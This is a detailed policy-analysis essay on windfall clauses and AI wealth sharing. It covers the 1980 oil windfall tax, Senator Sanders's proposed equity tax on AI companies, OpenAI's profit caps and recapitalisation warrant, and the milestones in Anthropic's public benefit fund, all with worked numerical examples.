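The failure of the 1980 revenue forecast is the lesson that applies most easily to windfall clauses. Congress based its plans on a boom that ended a few years later, while an automatic adjustment kept raising the baseline. A clause tied to gross world product (GWP) could also raise less than forecast if competition drove down the price of AI while the world economy grew. The distributor would therefore be unwise to promise anyone an income before the money arrived.

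The evidence on investment is harder to apply to AI because oil can't be moved, so a company that wants to extract American oil has to accept American taxes. AI developers have more choice about where to work, and their investors can move to a company that owes less. The 1980 tax did shift some business to imports, because it covered only domestic oil. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the lost domestic production equalled between 3% and 13% of imports. A clause that binds only some AI companies could likewise shift business to the others, and the shift might be larger, since customers can switch between AI models more easily than a country can replace its oil.

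Oil producers also could not pass the tax on to customers, because the world market set their price. An AI company with few rivals has more control over its prices and might raise them to recover part of a charge on its sales.

The biggest difference is in what investors expected. Producers had drilled the older wells when they could charge only the controlled price, so the gain from decontrol plainly had not persuaded them to drill. The buyers of Britain's utilities had also invested before the levy. Many people fund AI companies today because they hope for extraordinary profits. A charge on those profits removes part of the reason to invest, as the earlier examples of risky projects showed, unless it falls on gains that investors had not counted on.

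A tax on AI companies would be easier to administer in one way, because a few dozen companies are far simpler to monitor than a million owners of oil. But defining an AI business could be as contentious as sorting oil into categories.

### Senator Sanders's tax in shares

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A company whose AI businesses had more than $200 million in annual sales would owe a tax of half its equity, paid in shares to a new public fund. Existing companies would owe the tax 90 days after the bill became law, and newcomers within 90 days of qualifying, according to the bill's summary.

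The bill's threshold of $200 million in sales is very low by the standards of windfall clauses. One per cent of GWP is about $1.1 trillion, 5,500 times as much, and O'Keefe and colleagues' clause measures profit, which is normally much smaller than sales. The bill would not adjust its threshold for inflation or economic growth, so the threshold would fall in real terms.

The definition of an AI business covers data centres, chips and other hardware for AI, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a critical article whose headline mistakes a yearly payment for a monthly one, names Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would owe the tax. The bill's test counts only sales by a company's AI businesses, not money from all sources as the article claims. Companies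 with other businesses would have to separate them, and the tax would then apply only to the AI part.

The company would pay in new shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create 100 more for the Treasury. An investor who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. Whenever the company issued more shares, including to employees, it would also owe the Treasury an equal number.

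Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, valued the fund at $7 trillion at current share prices. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value every year, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each person in the country.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint its representatives to company boards. These representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of a company's profits. Sanders told reporters that this control is a purpose of the bill in its own right, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

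BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

### The case for a low sales threshold

A tax on profit would miss some of the best-known AI companies. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a survey from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. All three have sales, which are harder to reduce on paper than profit. A company without spare cash can still pay in shares.

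A low threshold also gives the public its stake before the companies become extremely rich, which would meet Huang and Manning's objection to the timing of windfall clauses. The government will not have paid for the stake, so it will lose no money on it if AI companies later disappoint. If they succeed, the fund will gain without anyone having to calculate a normal return.

In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue for the bill, which builds on their academic proposal. They say the public deserves a share because AI companies trained their models on people's work, often without permission. They also point out that taxes need not be paid in money. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to rebuild its oyster beds.

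### The case against it

Sales of $200 million are weak evidence of a windfall. A company that resells servers at a 5% margin would earn $10 million on those sales, perhaps less than a normal return, and would still lose half its equity.

The threshold also creates a severe notch. Suppose investors value a company at $4 billion when its AI sales are $199 million. If it sells another $2 million worth, its owners lose shares worth $2 billion, and the company's value would have to double to make up for the loss. Owners of a slow-growing company would do better to turn customers away. They could not avoid the threshold simply by splitting the business between subsidiaries, because the bill adds together the sales of companies under common control.

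A fast-growing start-up would still cross the threshold, but its investors would take the tax into account from the beginning. In the earlier example of a $100 investment with a one-in-ten chance of paying back $1,100, losing half the shares on success would cut the average payback from $110 to $55. The tax mostly takes value that past investment created when it falls on existing companies, but it halves the reward for creating new ones.

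Even companies that had already paid would find it hard to raise money by selling shares. Suppose such a company has 200 shares worth $5 each, half of them in the fund, and sells 20 new ones for $100. It must give the fund another 20 for nothing. For all 240 shares to be worth $5 each, the $100 has to add $200 to the company's value. A project paid for from the company's own profits does not have this problem, because the fund shares the cost. The rule would therefore be hardest on companies that still depend on selling shares, as young AI companies usually do.

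In *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*, the Windfall Trust, which studies how to share the gains from AI, raises the broader worry that investors may leave because a government that has taken shares once might do it again. It adds that the profits from AI could go to suppliers, businesses that use AI or consumers instead of the leading developers. The bill's broad definition covers suppliers because it includes chips and data centres, but a bank or law firm that grew rich by using AI would owe nothing.

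Much of the damage to investment comes from the 50% rate, not the low threshold. If the company in the start-up example owed 2% of its shares instead of 50%, the average payback would be $107.80. A tax that started at about 2% and rose gradually with the size of the company could still give the public an early stake, but not the control that Sanders values most.

### Whether shares can pay for anything

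A fund that holds only shares can distribute money only if the companies pay dividends or the fund sells shares or borrows. Avi-Yonah (2026) points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies do not typically pay dividends. Selling shares shrinks the fund's stake, which may eventually disappear, while collecting more shares every year could squeeze out the other owners.

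Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, though he conceded to Roll Call that many AI companies are not profitable. Because the fund would own half of each company and receive the same dividend per share as other shareholders, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that the fund could regularly sell some of its shares, while Roll Call reports that the bill forbids this. The bill's text provides that no payment from the fund shall require a sale, which could be read either way. In their academic proposal, Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggested borrowing against the shares, which would raise cash early but expose the public to losses if share prices fell.

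Reason objects that the bill would depress the share prices behind the $7 trillion estimate, particularly because the fund's representatives could vote against a company's financial interests. The American Action Forum adds that placing government representatives on the boards of rival companies could weaken competition, although the bill forbids the commission from coordinating them. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that a government that owns part of an AI company cannot regulate it neutrally.

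Avi-Yonah, by contrast, thinks regulation is the best reason for the government to own shares. He would give the government a golden share, a special share with decisive voting rights. One such share would provide control without halving what investors own, but it would raise no money, so it could not replace a windfall clause.

### A windfall profits tax and the other options

Ramzanali's October 2026 survey lists 34 ways to tax AI, including a windfall profits tax, taxes on AI companies' revenue, and taxes on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. It doesn't recommend any of them over the others.

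At present, a tax on windfall profits would fall mainly on the companies that supply AI developers or distribute their products. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are highly profitable and received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Some of these breaks let companies deduct the cost of equipment early, so a windfall tax on taxable income would start later than one on the profits that companies report to shareholders. A tax with a sales threshold can reach the developers now, before they earn enough to meet a profit threshold.

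Andrew Lautz of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a research group, says in CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* that strong profits at AI companies could be a signal for lawmakers to act. If lawmakers waited for that signal, investors would already have committed much of their money without knowing what the tax would be. Announcing a threshold in advance lets investors take it into account, though it also gives them a chance to invest elsewhere.

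President Trump's administration has explored a voluntary arrangement in which AI companies would give the public a stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz fear that companies would offer non-voting shares in return for lenient regulation, and that this administration or the next could cancel the deal. A windfall clause is also voluntary, and it gives the public no voting rights unless the drafters add them. But if a binding contract requires the company to pay an independent distributor, a change of government alone would not release the company from that obligation.

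## OpenAI's profit caps and the triggers that replaced them

In 2019, OpenAI adopted a rule for sharing extraordinary gains. It dropped the rule in 2025, while it was still losing money. No other leading AI company has come as close to trying a windfall clause. OpenAI also helped fund the 2020 report by O'Keefe and colleagues, which listed profit caps among the variants of its proposed windfall clause.

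OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and soon found that donations would not pay for the computing power it wanted. In March 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors. It limited the first investors to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company (OpenAI, 2019). Employees' stakes had caps too.

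### What had to happen before the public gained

The baseline was the amount each investor had put in, and the trigger measure was the amount the company had paid that investor. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which had to return $1 billion before the cap applied. The company would have to pay out far more than that in total, because the investor shares the profits with other owners. The last column of the table assumes the investor is entitled to 10% of all payouts.

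| Invested | Cap | Most the investor can receive | Paid to all owners by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 100 times | $1bn | $10bn |
| $1bn | 100 times | $100bn | $1tn |
| $1bn | 7 times | $7bn | $70bn |

A cap of this kind doesn't require a figure for world output or a definition of normal profit. It can also allow for risk. OpenAI described the multiple of 100 as "commensurate with the risks in front of us". An investor with a 1% chance of reaching the cap and a 99% chance of getting nothing would only break even on average. To earn 10% a year over ten years, the investor would need about a 2.6% chance of reaching the cap.

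But the multiple took no account of time. A hundredfold return is about 58% a year over ten years and 17% over thirty. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, says the company had warned investors that it might never make a profit and might reinvest all its cash. Because only payouts counted towards the caps, reinvestment would have postponed the public's share along with the investors' returns.

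The marginal rate above the cap was 100%, as in Bostrom's original idea, but investors would not all reach their caps at the same time. An investor who joined later might still be far below their cap when the first investors had reached theirs.

### Lower multiples and rising caps

OpenAI negotiated each later investor's cap separately and expected the multiples to fall as the risk fell. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft invested in July 2019 and was not part of the first round. By 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

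The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them about every four years.

| Year | A cap of 100 times | A cap of 7 times | Most a $10m investor could receive under the first cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 7 | $1bn |
| 2030 | 249 | 17 | $2.5bn |
| 2035 | 619 | 43 | $6.2bn |
| 2040 | 1,541 | 108 | $15.4bn |

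By 2040, an investor who negotiated a sevenfold cap would have a higher cap than the first investors had in 2019. A stake growing by 15% a year, a return that would delight most investors, would fall further below its cap every year. Some yearly rise is reasonable because investors who wait longer need a larger total, but 20% is well above the 10% normal return in the earlier examples.

OpenAI never published the full set of caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, points out that without them, outsiders cannot fully assess what the nonprofit gave up.

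### The $100 billion trigger in the Microsoft agreement

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology originally excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition leaves room for dispute. In 2023 the two companies agreed on a more concrete test, which The Information revealed in December 2024. According to its report, as quoted by software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which was about $100 billion.

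The $100 billion figure is a total over any number of years, so it is much lower than the 2020 proposal's threshold of about $1.1 trillion in a single year. A company earning $20 billion a year would reach it in five years. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* puts the partnership at $14 billion, so if most of the $100 billion was Microsoft's, its cap was about seven times its investment, which fits Altman's remark about single digits.

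Slashdot reports that reaching the trigger would have let OpenAI end some of its agreements with Microsoft. This would not in itself have moved any money to the public. But the trigger figure was the sum of the earliest investors' caps, and any further profits on their stakes would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI could therefore have ended the agreements at roughly the profit level where the public's share began.

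The test was still open to dispute because it required only that systems be able to generate the profits, and OpenAI could have used a forecast to argue this long before the money arrived. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. It had a strong incentive to claim early that it had met the test, which Microsoft had a strong incentive to contest.

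In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032, so it would now lose much less after a verified claim. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. By late April 2026, Willison was describing the AGI clause as dead.

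### The new terms of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed what it calls a recapitalisation, which replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The chair of the board announced it in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The foundation's shares gain and lose value with everyone else's, so this part of the arrangement has no threshold.

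The foundation also holds a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a set price. It will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years (by October 2040). That requires growth of 16.6% a year; at 10%, the price would reach only 4.2 times its starting level.

The milestone depends on OpenAI's share price rather than its total value. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time of the deal, so a tenfold share price meant a value of $5 trillion. If OpenAI raises money by issuing 25% more shares, it will have to be worth $6.25 trillion before the share price has risen tenfold. Share price is a sensible measure because money from new investors is not a gain.

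OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, and PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, complains that investors therefore cannot model how much it would dilute them. It is also unclear whether the milestone is a kink or a notch. OpenAI says the foundation will receive more equity the further the price exceeds the set price, which describes a kink, with nothing owed at exactly ten times. But according to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete, a source told The Information that the foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a value of $5 trillion.

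Suppose the warrant covers ten new shares for every hundred that exist. If the foundation must pay the tenfold price for them, it gains nothing at a company value of $5 trillion and about $455 billion at $10 trillion. If it can buy them for almost nothing once the share price passes the milestone, it gains about $455 billion at $5 trillion. Under the second version, crossing the milestone would cost the other shareholders about 9% of the value of their shares, so in the autumn of 2040 they would be better off with a share price just below the milestone than just above it.

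Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the milestone gives the foundation a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better. This concern is serious because the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. But if only the price in 2040 counts, as OpenAI's explanation suggests, the foundation gains nothing by reaching the milestone early, and it could lose the whole award if a disaster happened before 2040. Its 26% stake probably gives it a stronger interest in the company's commercial success, since any rise in the share price makes the stake more valuable.

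The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities in their states and could have sued to stop the deal. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of the attorney general's three main concerns, and she hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes his consent depend on the deal being financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit. Neither document gives the size of the stake or the terms of the warrant. Their detailed conditions cover control, safety and reporting, and none sets a minimum share of OpenAI's wealth that must reach the public.

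### What the nonprofit gave up and what it got

Before the deal, the nonprofit had about 2% of the equity, according to 2023 press reports that Not For Private Gain cites. It also had a right to everything above the caps. The value of that right depends on the sum of all the other owners' caps, which is unknown, so the table uses three possible totals. The first two are guesses, and the third is what $1 trillion in 2025 would become by 2040 if the caps rose by 20% a year. The table also assumes that the owners eventually receive the company's full value, that the nonprofit gets 2% until the others have reached their caps, and that new shares do not dilute its 26%.

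| Company value | Old terms, caps total $1tn | Old terms, caps total $3tn | Old terms, caps total $15.4tn | New terms, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500bn | $10bn | $10bn | $10bn | $130bn |
| $2tn | $1tn | $40bn | $40bn | $520bn |
| $5tn | $4tn | $2tn | $100bn | $1.3tn |
| $30.9tn | $29.9tn | $27.9tn | $15.5tn | $8.0tn |

The last row uses a scenario from *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, which combines economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI would be worth with an assumed share for OpenAI.

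The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, and the old ones are better if it does extraordinarily well. With caps of $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get the same amount under either set of terms at a company value of about $1.35 trillion. With caps of $3 trillion, that point is about $4.05 trillion. The warrant narrows the gap above $5 trillion but probably doesn't close it. To close the gap at $5 trillion, the warrant would have to bring in $2.7 trillion if the caps were $1 trillion, several times what The Information's source suggested. If the caps were $3 trillion, it would have to bring in $700 billion, which is at least conceivable.

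Even a small chance of the higher outcomes makes the old claim valuable. Leaving out the warrant, if OpenAI ends up worth either $500 billion or $5 trillion and the caps total $1 trillion, a 5% chance of the higher value is enough to make the old terms worth more on average than the new ones. If the caps total $3 trillion, the chance has to be about 15%.

The yearly rise could reverse this result. If OpenAI applied it to every cap, the old terms would have given the nonprofit only $100 billion from a company worth $5 trillion in 2040, and the new terms would give it more unless the company were worth over about $21 trillion. Critics who compare the 26% with everything above a fixed cap may therefore overstate the nonprofit's loss. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the caps.

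### Why OpenAI wanted the caps gone

In its letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because its structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity". Those who did invest made their funding conditional on a change to that structure. OpenAI also compared itself with rivals that had no such limits, including Meta, which planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google, which planned to spend $75 billion. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* recounts that Altman gave a different reason when he announced the change. He wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

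Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist quoted in the same article, replied that a cap of 100 times "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". That is persuasive for the first investors, but later investors had much lower caps. Someone who invested when the company was valued at $300 billion, with a sevenfold cap, would reach the cap at a valuation of about $2.1 trillion, ignoring dilution. An investor hoping for the next trillion-dollar company would care about that limit and could avoid it by investing in a competitor.

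The article argues that caps matter only if the company does extremely well, so investors would fight them only if they saw a real chance of the company reaching them. This seems right, and it fits the earlier point that a promise of windfall profits is cheap only while the windfall is remote. It also means that OpenAI's complaint about fundraising and the critics' complaint about a lost fortune support each other, because if the caps were deterring investors, the right to the profits above them was valuable.

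Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* uses this to price the right. Writing in September 2025, the day after OpenAI said the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, the consumer group argued that the company should pay at least the difference between its value without the caps and what its value would have been with them. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to about $500 billion in less than two years, partly, in the group's view, because investors expected the caps to be removed. The principle is sound but hard to apply, because OpenAI's sales and technology were also improving quickly over the same period.

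The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and ended up with about a quarter. His description fits the scenarios in which OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, but in the others the nonprofit would have received very little. OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would reportedly have left it with about $30 billion.

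OpenAI's nonprofit board unanimously approved the change that ended the profit caps, so investors did not need to defeat the nonprofit in court, as Leike had imagined a company doing to escape a windfall clause. After the deal, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. A contract with an independent distributor would have been harder to undo. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such a contract, but they also expected companies to sign while a windfall was improbable and to honor the agreement as a windfall became more likely. OpenAI's caps were removed after six years, before they had produced any payments.

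### The approach to a stock-market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic did. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion. OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December.

In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. If the foundation has neither bought nor sold shares, this implies that the share price has risen by about 54% since the deal and that new shares have diluted its stake to between 23% and 24%. The share price would have to grow by about 14% a year from that level to pass the milestone in 2040, and the company would have to be worth at least $5.5 trillion.

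If OpenAI listed its shares, the warrant would depend on their market price instead of the prices OpenAI agrees with private investors. Companies that sell shares to the American public normally have to describe their outstanding warrants, so the prospectus may reveal how much the foundation stands to gain.

The fixed stake lets the foundation spend money long before 2040. It has committed $25 billion, with no timetable, to health and protection against AI's risks. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain objects that $1 billion is less than 1% of the foundation's assets, while American law requires ordinary private foundations to spend 5%.

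Pollard and Grantham-Philips count OpenAI among the companies that were outlining plans to share their wealth before going public. OpenAI's most specific proposal is that several AI companies should each give the US government 5% of their equity. The idea suits President Trump, who ordered plans for a national wealth fund in 2025 and promised in June 2026 that AI would make the public "very rich" (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Zuckerman suspects that such a fund may mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition. Like Anthropic's initial pledge of 5% of its shares, OpenAI's proposal has no threshold.

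OpenAI has not said whose shares it would give. At a value of $852 billion, 5% of the company is worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, every owner would give up a twentieth of its stake, and the foundation would lose about $10 billion. If the shares came from the foundation, it would lose more than a fifth of its stake and the other investors would lose nothing. The government would gain $43 billion either way, but in the second case all of it would come from a charity that already exists to benefit the public.

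## Anthropic's share pledge and its valuation milestones

On 18 October 2026, a month before it listed its shares, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The announcement said Anthropic's board could then add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above "a set baseline", but did not specify the baseline. OpenAI's warrant also depends on how far the company's value rises.

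Eight days later Anthropic filed its S-1, the document in which a company describes itself to American regulators and investors before it sells shares to the public. The filing contains a more exact rule. *Five Percent, If* (2026), a commentary by Token Runner, a site that discloses its use of Claude, quotes the rule and compares it with the announcement.

| Term | Announcement, 18 October | S-1, 26 October |
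|---|---|---|
| Trigger measure | Company value | Share price |
| Baseline | Unnamed | Offer price in the listing |
| Each step | 50% "above a set baseline" | 50% above the previous milestone |
| How long the rise must last | Not stated | 90 of the last 120 trading days |
| Size of each addition | 2% | Up to 2% |
| Stockholder vote | Required | Not mentioned |

Anthropic priced its shares at $83.00 on 18 November, which set the baseline (Anthropic, 2026). Each milestone is 50% above the previous one, starting from that price, so the milestones are $124.50, $186.75, about $280 and so on. A milestone is met only if the closing price has been above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days and the average over the ten days before the fund receives new shares is also above it. The rule that Token Runner quotes has no ceiling or end date.

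### How much of the plan is binding

According to the S-1, Anthropic has already made the first contribution to the fund, giving it 846,840,960 shares. That was 5% of Anthropic's total at the end of June, counting shares it might still have to issue to employees and others. The contributed shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

It is unclear whether stockholders approved this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that their approval was still pending on 21 October. Five days later, the S-1 reported the contribution as complete without mentioning a vote, and Token Runner could not determine whether one took place. Stockholders may well have agreed in between, since Delaware law generally lets them consent in writing without a meeting.

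The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so in economic terms the company has given shares to itself. Nobody outside Anthropic gains until the fund gives something away. The S-1 excludes these shares from the accounting share count while the subsidiary holds them. Anthropic's board decides what the fund distributes until it approves another arrangement, and it may donate, transfer or sell the shares.

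Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, objects in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that an LLC does not have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take the money back. An ordinary foundation with a holding of this size would have to spend about $5 billion a year, given the 5% annual requirement and a share price of $120, roughly the price in early December. EconoTimes also reports a concern from Brian Mittendorf, the accounting chair at Ohio State University, that payments outside conventional charity would make the public benefit harder to assess.

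Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a tax-exempt charity so that it could move between different forms of giving, such as large grants to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups. It gives the example of workers who lose out as AI changes the labour market. It had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem, and it thinks bolder approaches may be necessary. This is a reasonable argument, because a charity might struggle to justify payments to well-off programmers who lose their jobs. But the argument doesn't explain why the LLC shouldn't have independent owners. It could still make the same payments, and Anthropic could not take the shares back.

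The later additions bind the company even less, because the board "may, in its discretion" issue up to 2% at each milestone and could issue nothing. Under the 2020 windfall clause, a company that crosses the threshold owes money, whereas reaching a milestone here only permits the board to issue shares. Anthropic compares its plan with the escalating share awards that technology companies often offer their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public benefit instead. The comparison makes the plan look slightly better than it is, since an executive who meets the conditions of such an award is normally entitled to the shares.

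The permission is still useful because investors who bought at $83 had notice that the board might dilute them, which makes it harder for them to complain later. If the board let a published milestone pass without adding shares, it would also be expected to explain why.

Much then depends on the seven directors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the final prospectus, that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of them. The founders control a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, enough to choose the other three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so the directors they pick may be more willing than most to part with shares. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

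The directors also have more legal discretion than those of an ordinary Delaware company because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. They must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated public purpose. They would therefore not have to justify a large gift mainly by the goodwill it would bring the company, which is the defense O'Keefe and colleagues expected directors to use.

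### What makes up the 20%

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will be dedicated to the public good. Of these, only the 5% of its shares committed to a public benefit fund was new in October. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) distinguishes the fund from two older commitments. The founders have pledged to donate 80% of their holdings, and about half of the employees take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge.

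Anthropic does not specify how the remaining 15% is divided between founders and employees, but the founders' wealth allows a rough estimate. Caproasia's *United States AI Research Startup Anthropic 7 Co-Founders Fortune Increased* put their combined fortune at $112 billion after the last private funding round valued the company at $965 billion. That fortune equals 11.6% of the valuation, and 80% of it is about 9% of the valuation. Employees' pledges and the company's match would then make up the other 6% or so.

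The founders' and employees' pledges do not depend on the milestones. The founders give from their own holdings, which dilutes nobody, while the company pays for the match, an expense of $541 million in 2025.

The fund's percentage has already shrunk. Anthropic (2026) reported selling about 1.1 billion new shares in the listing and another 313 million to seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia. If nothing else changed, the fund now holds about 4.4% of the company's shares. To keep its percentage constant, the fund would have to receive new shares whenever the company issued some. Sanders's bill requires this, but it would harm fundraising, as described earlier.

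### Where the milestones fall

*Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. This is consistent with the Associated Press's figure of roughly $1.75 trillion after a 17% rise on the first day. The first milestone therefore corresponds to a value of about $2.25 trillion.

The shares came close to the $124.50 milestone within weeks. According to Fortune, they stood at about $120 on 4 December, about 45% above the offer price and 3.5% short of the milestone. Even if they had closed above it every day from 7 December, the board would have had to wait until the 90th trading day, in mid-April 2027, to act. The early trading shows why the rule needs a waiting period. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day, and Fortune reported that they fell below $83 within a week of the listing.

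Before the S-1 appeared, the $965 billion valuation from May 2026 was a natural guess for the baseline, and it was unclear whether the steps would compound. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), a machine-written audit of the announcement, pointed out that from a baseline of $965 billion, a value of $2 trillion would pass one step on one reading and two on the other. The table gives the company value at each step for both baselines and both readings, assuming Anthropic issues no more shares.

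| Step | Actual milestone per share | From $1.5tn, compounding | From $1.5tn, equal steps | From $965bn, compounding | From $965bn, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $124.50 | $2.25tn | $2.25tn | $1.45tn | $1.45tn |
| 2 | $186.75 | $3.38tn | $3.00tn | $2.17tn | $1.93tn |
| 3 | $280.13 | $5.06tn | $3.75tn | $3.26tn | $2.41tn |
| 4 | $420.19 | $7.59tn | $4.50tn | $4.89tn | $2.90tn |
| 5 | $630.28 | $11.39tn | $5.25tn | $7.33tn | $3.38tn |

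In early December Anthropic was worth just under $2.2 trillion and had passed no steps under the actual rule. If the steps had been measured from the May valuation, it would have passed two equal steps, or one compounding step with the next almost exactly at its December valuation.

With compounding steps, the lower baseline keeps the fund about one step ahead at every later valuation, a lead worth up to 2% of the company. With equal steps, the lead grows as the valuation rises. At $4.5 trillion, the fund would have passed four steps from the higher baseline and seven from the lower one.

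Using the offer price as the baseline also exempts earlier investors' gains from before the listing. If the May valuation counted the same shares as the S-1, it implies a price of about $57 a share. The rise from $57 to $83 added about $440 billion to the value of the shares that existed before the listing, and none of that gain counts towards a milestone. This is arguably fair, because the people who bought at $83 did not receive it. A baseline of $57 would have put the first milestone at about $85.50, so the new stockholders could have faced dilution after a rise of only 3%.

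On that day, the two measures would have differed on whether Anthropic had reached a first step. At the offer price, each share was worth 46% more than in May, just short of the step. The whole company was worth 55% more, which is past it, but that figure includes about $118 billion that Anthropic had raised by selling new shares.

### What compounding does to the rate

At each compounding milestone, a third of the company's value is new since the previous one. If the board adds the full 2% each time, the fund receives about 6% of that new value. The additions work like a flat 6% charge on gains in value. The 20% rate in the 2020 windfall schedule is much higher, but it applies to yearly profit. The fund's existing shares also gain value.

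If the milestones were an equal number of dollars apart, the fund would receive a rising percentage of each gain in the company's value, because 2% of the company would be worth more at each milestone. By the fifth milestone, at 3.5 times the baseline, the fund would receive about 14% of the latest gain.

The choice between compounding and equal steps makes little difference at first but a great deal later. Suppose the share price reaches ten times the offer price and the fund has sold nothing. The price would have passed five compounding steps, and the fund could own about 13% of the company. With equal steps, the price would have passed 18, and the fund could own a third. Investors would probably resist a rule that gave the fund that much, and a board with discretion might never carry it out. Compounding steps are more credible, but the public's percentage would grow slowly under them even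 if Anthropic became far larger than any company today.

### A high share price without much profit

The triggers are share prices, though Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, described them as unspecified revenue targets. Anthropic could reach these prices with very little profit, so a clause based on profit would start much later. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which over a year would be about $7.4 billion of operating profit. A company value of $2.25 trillion is about 300 times that profit.

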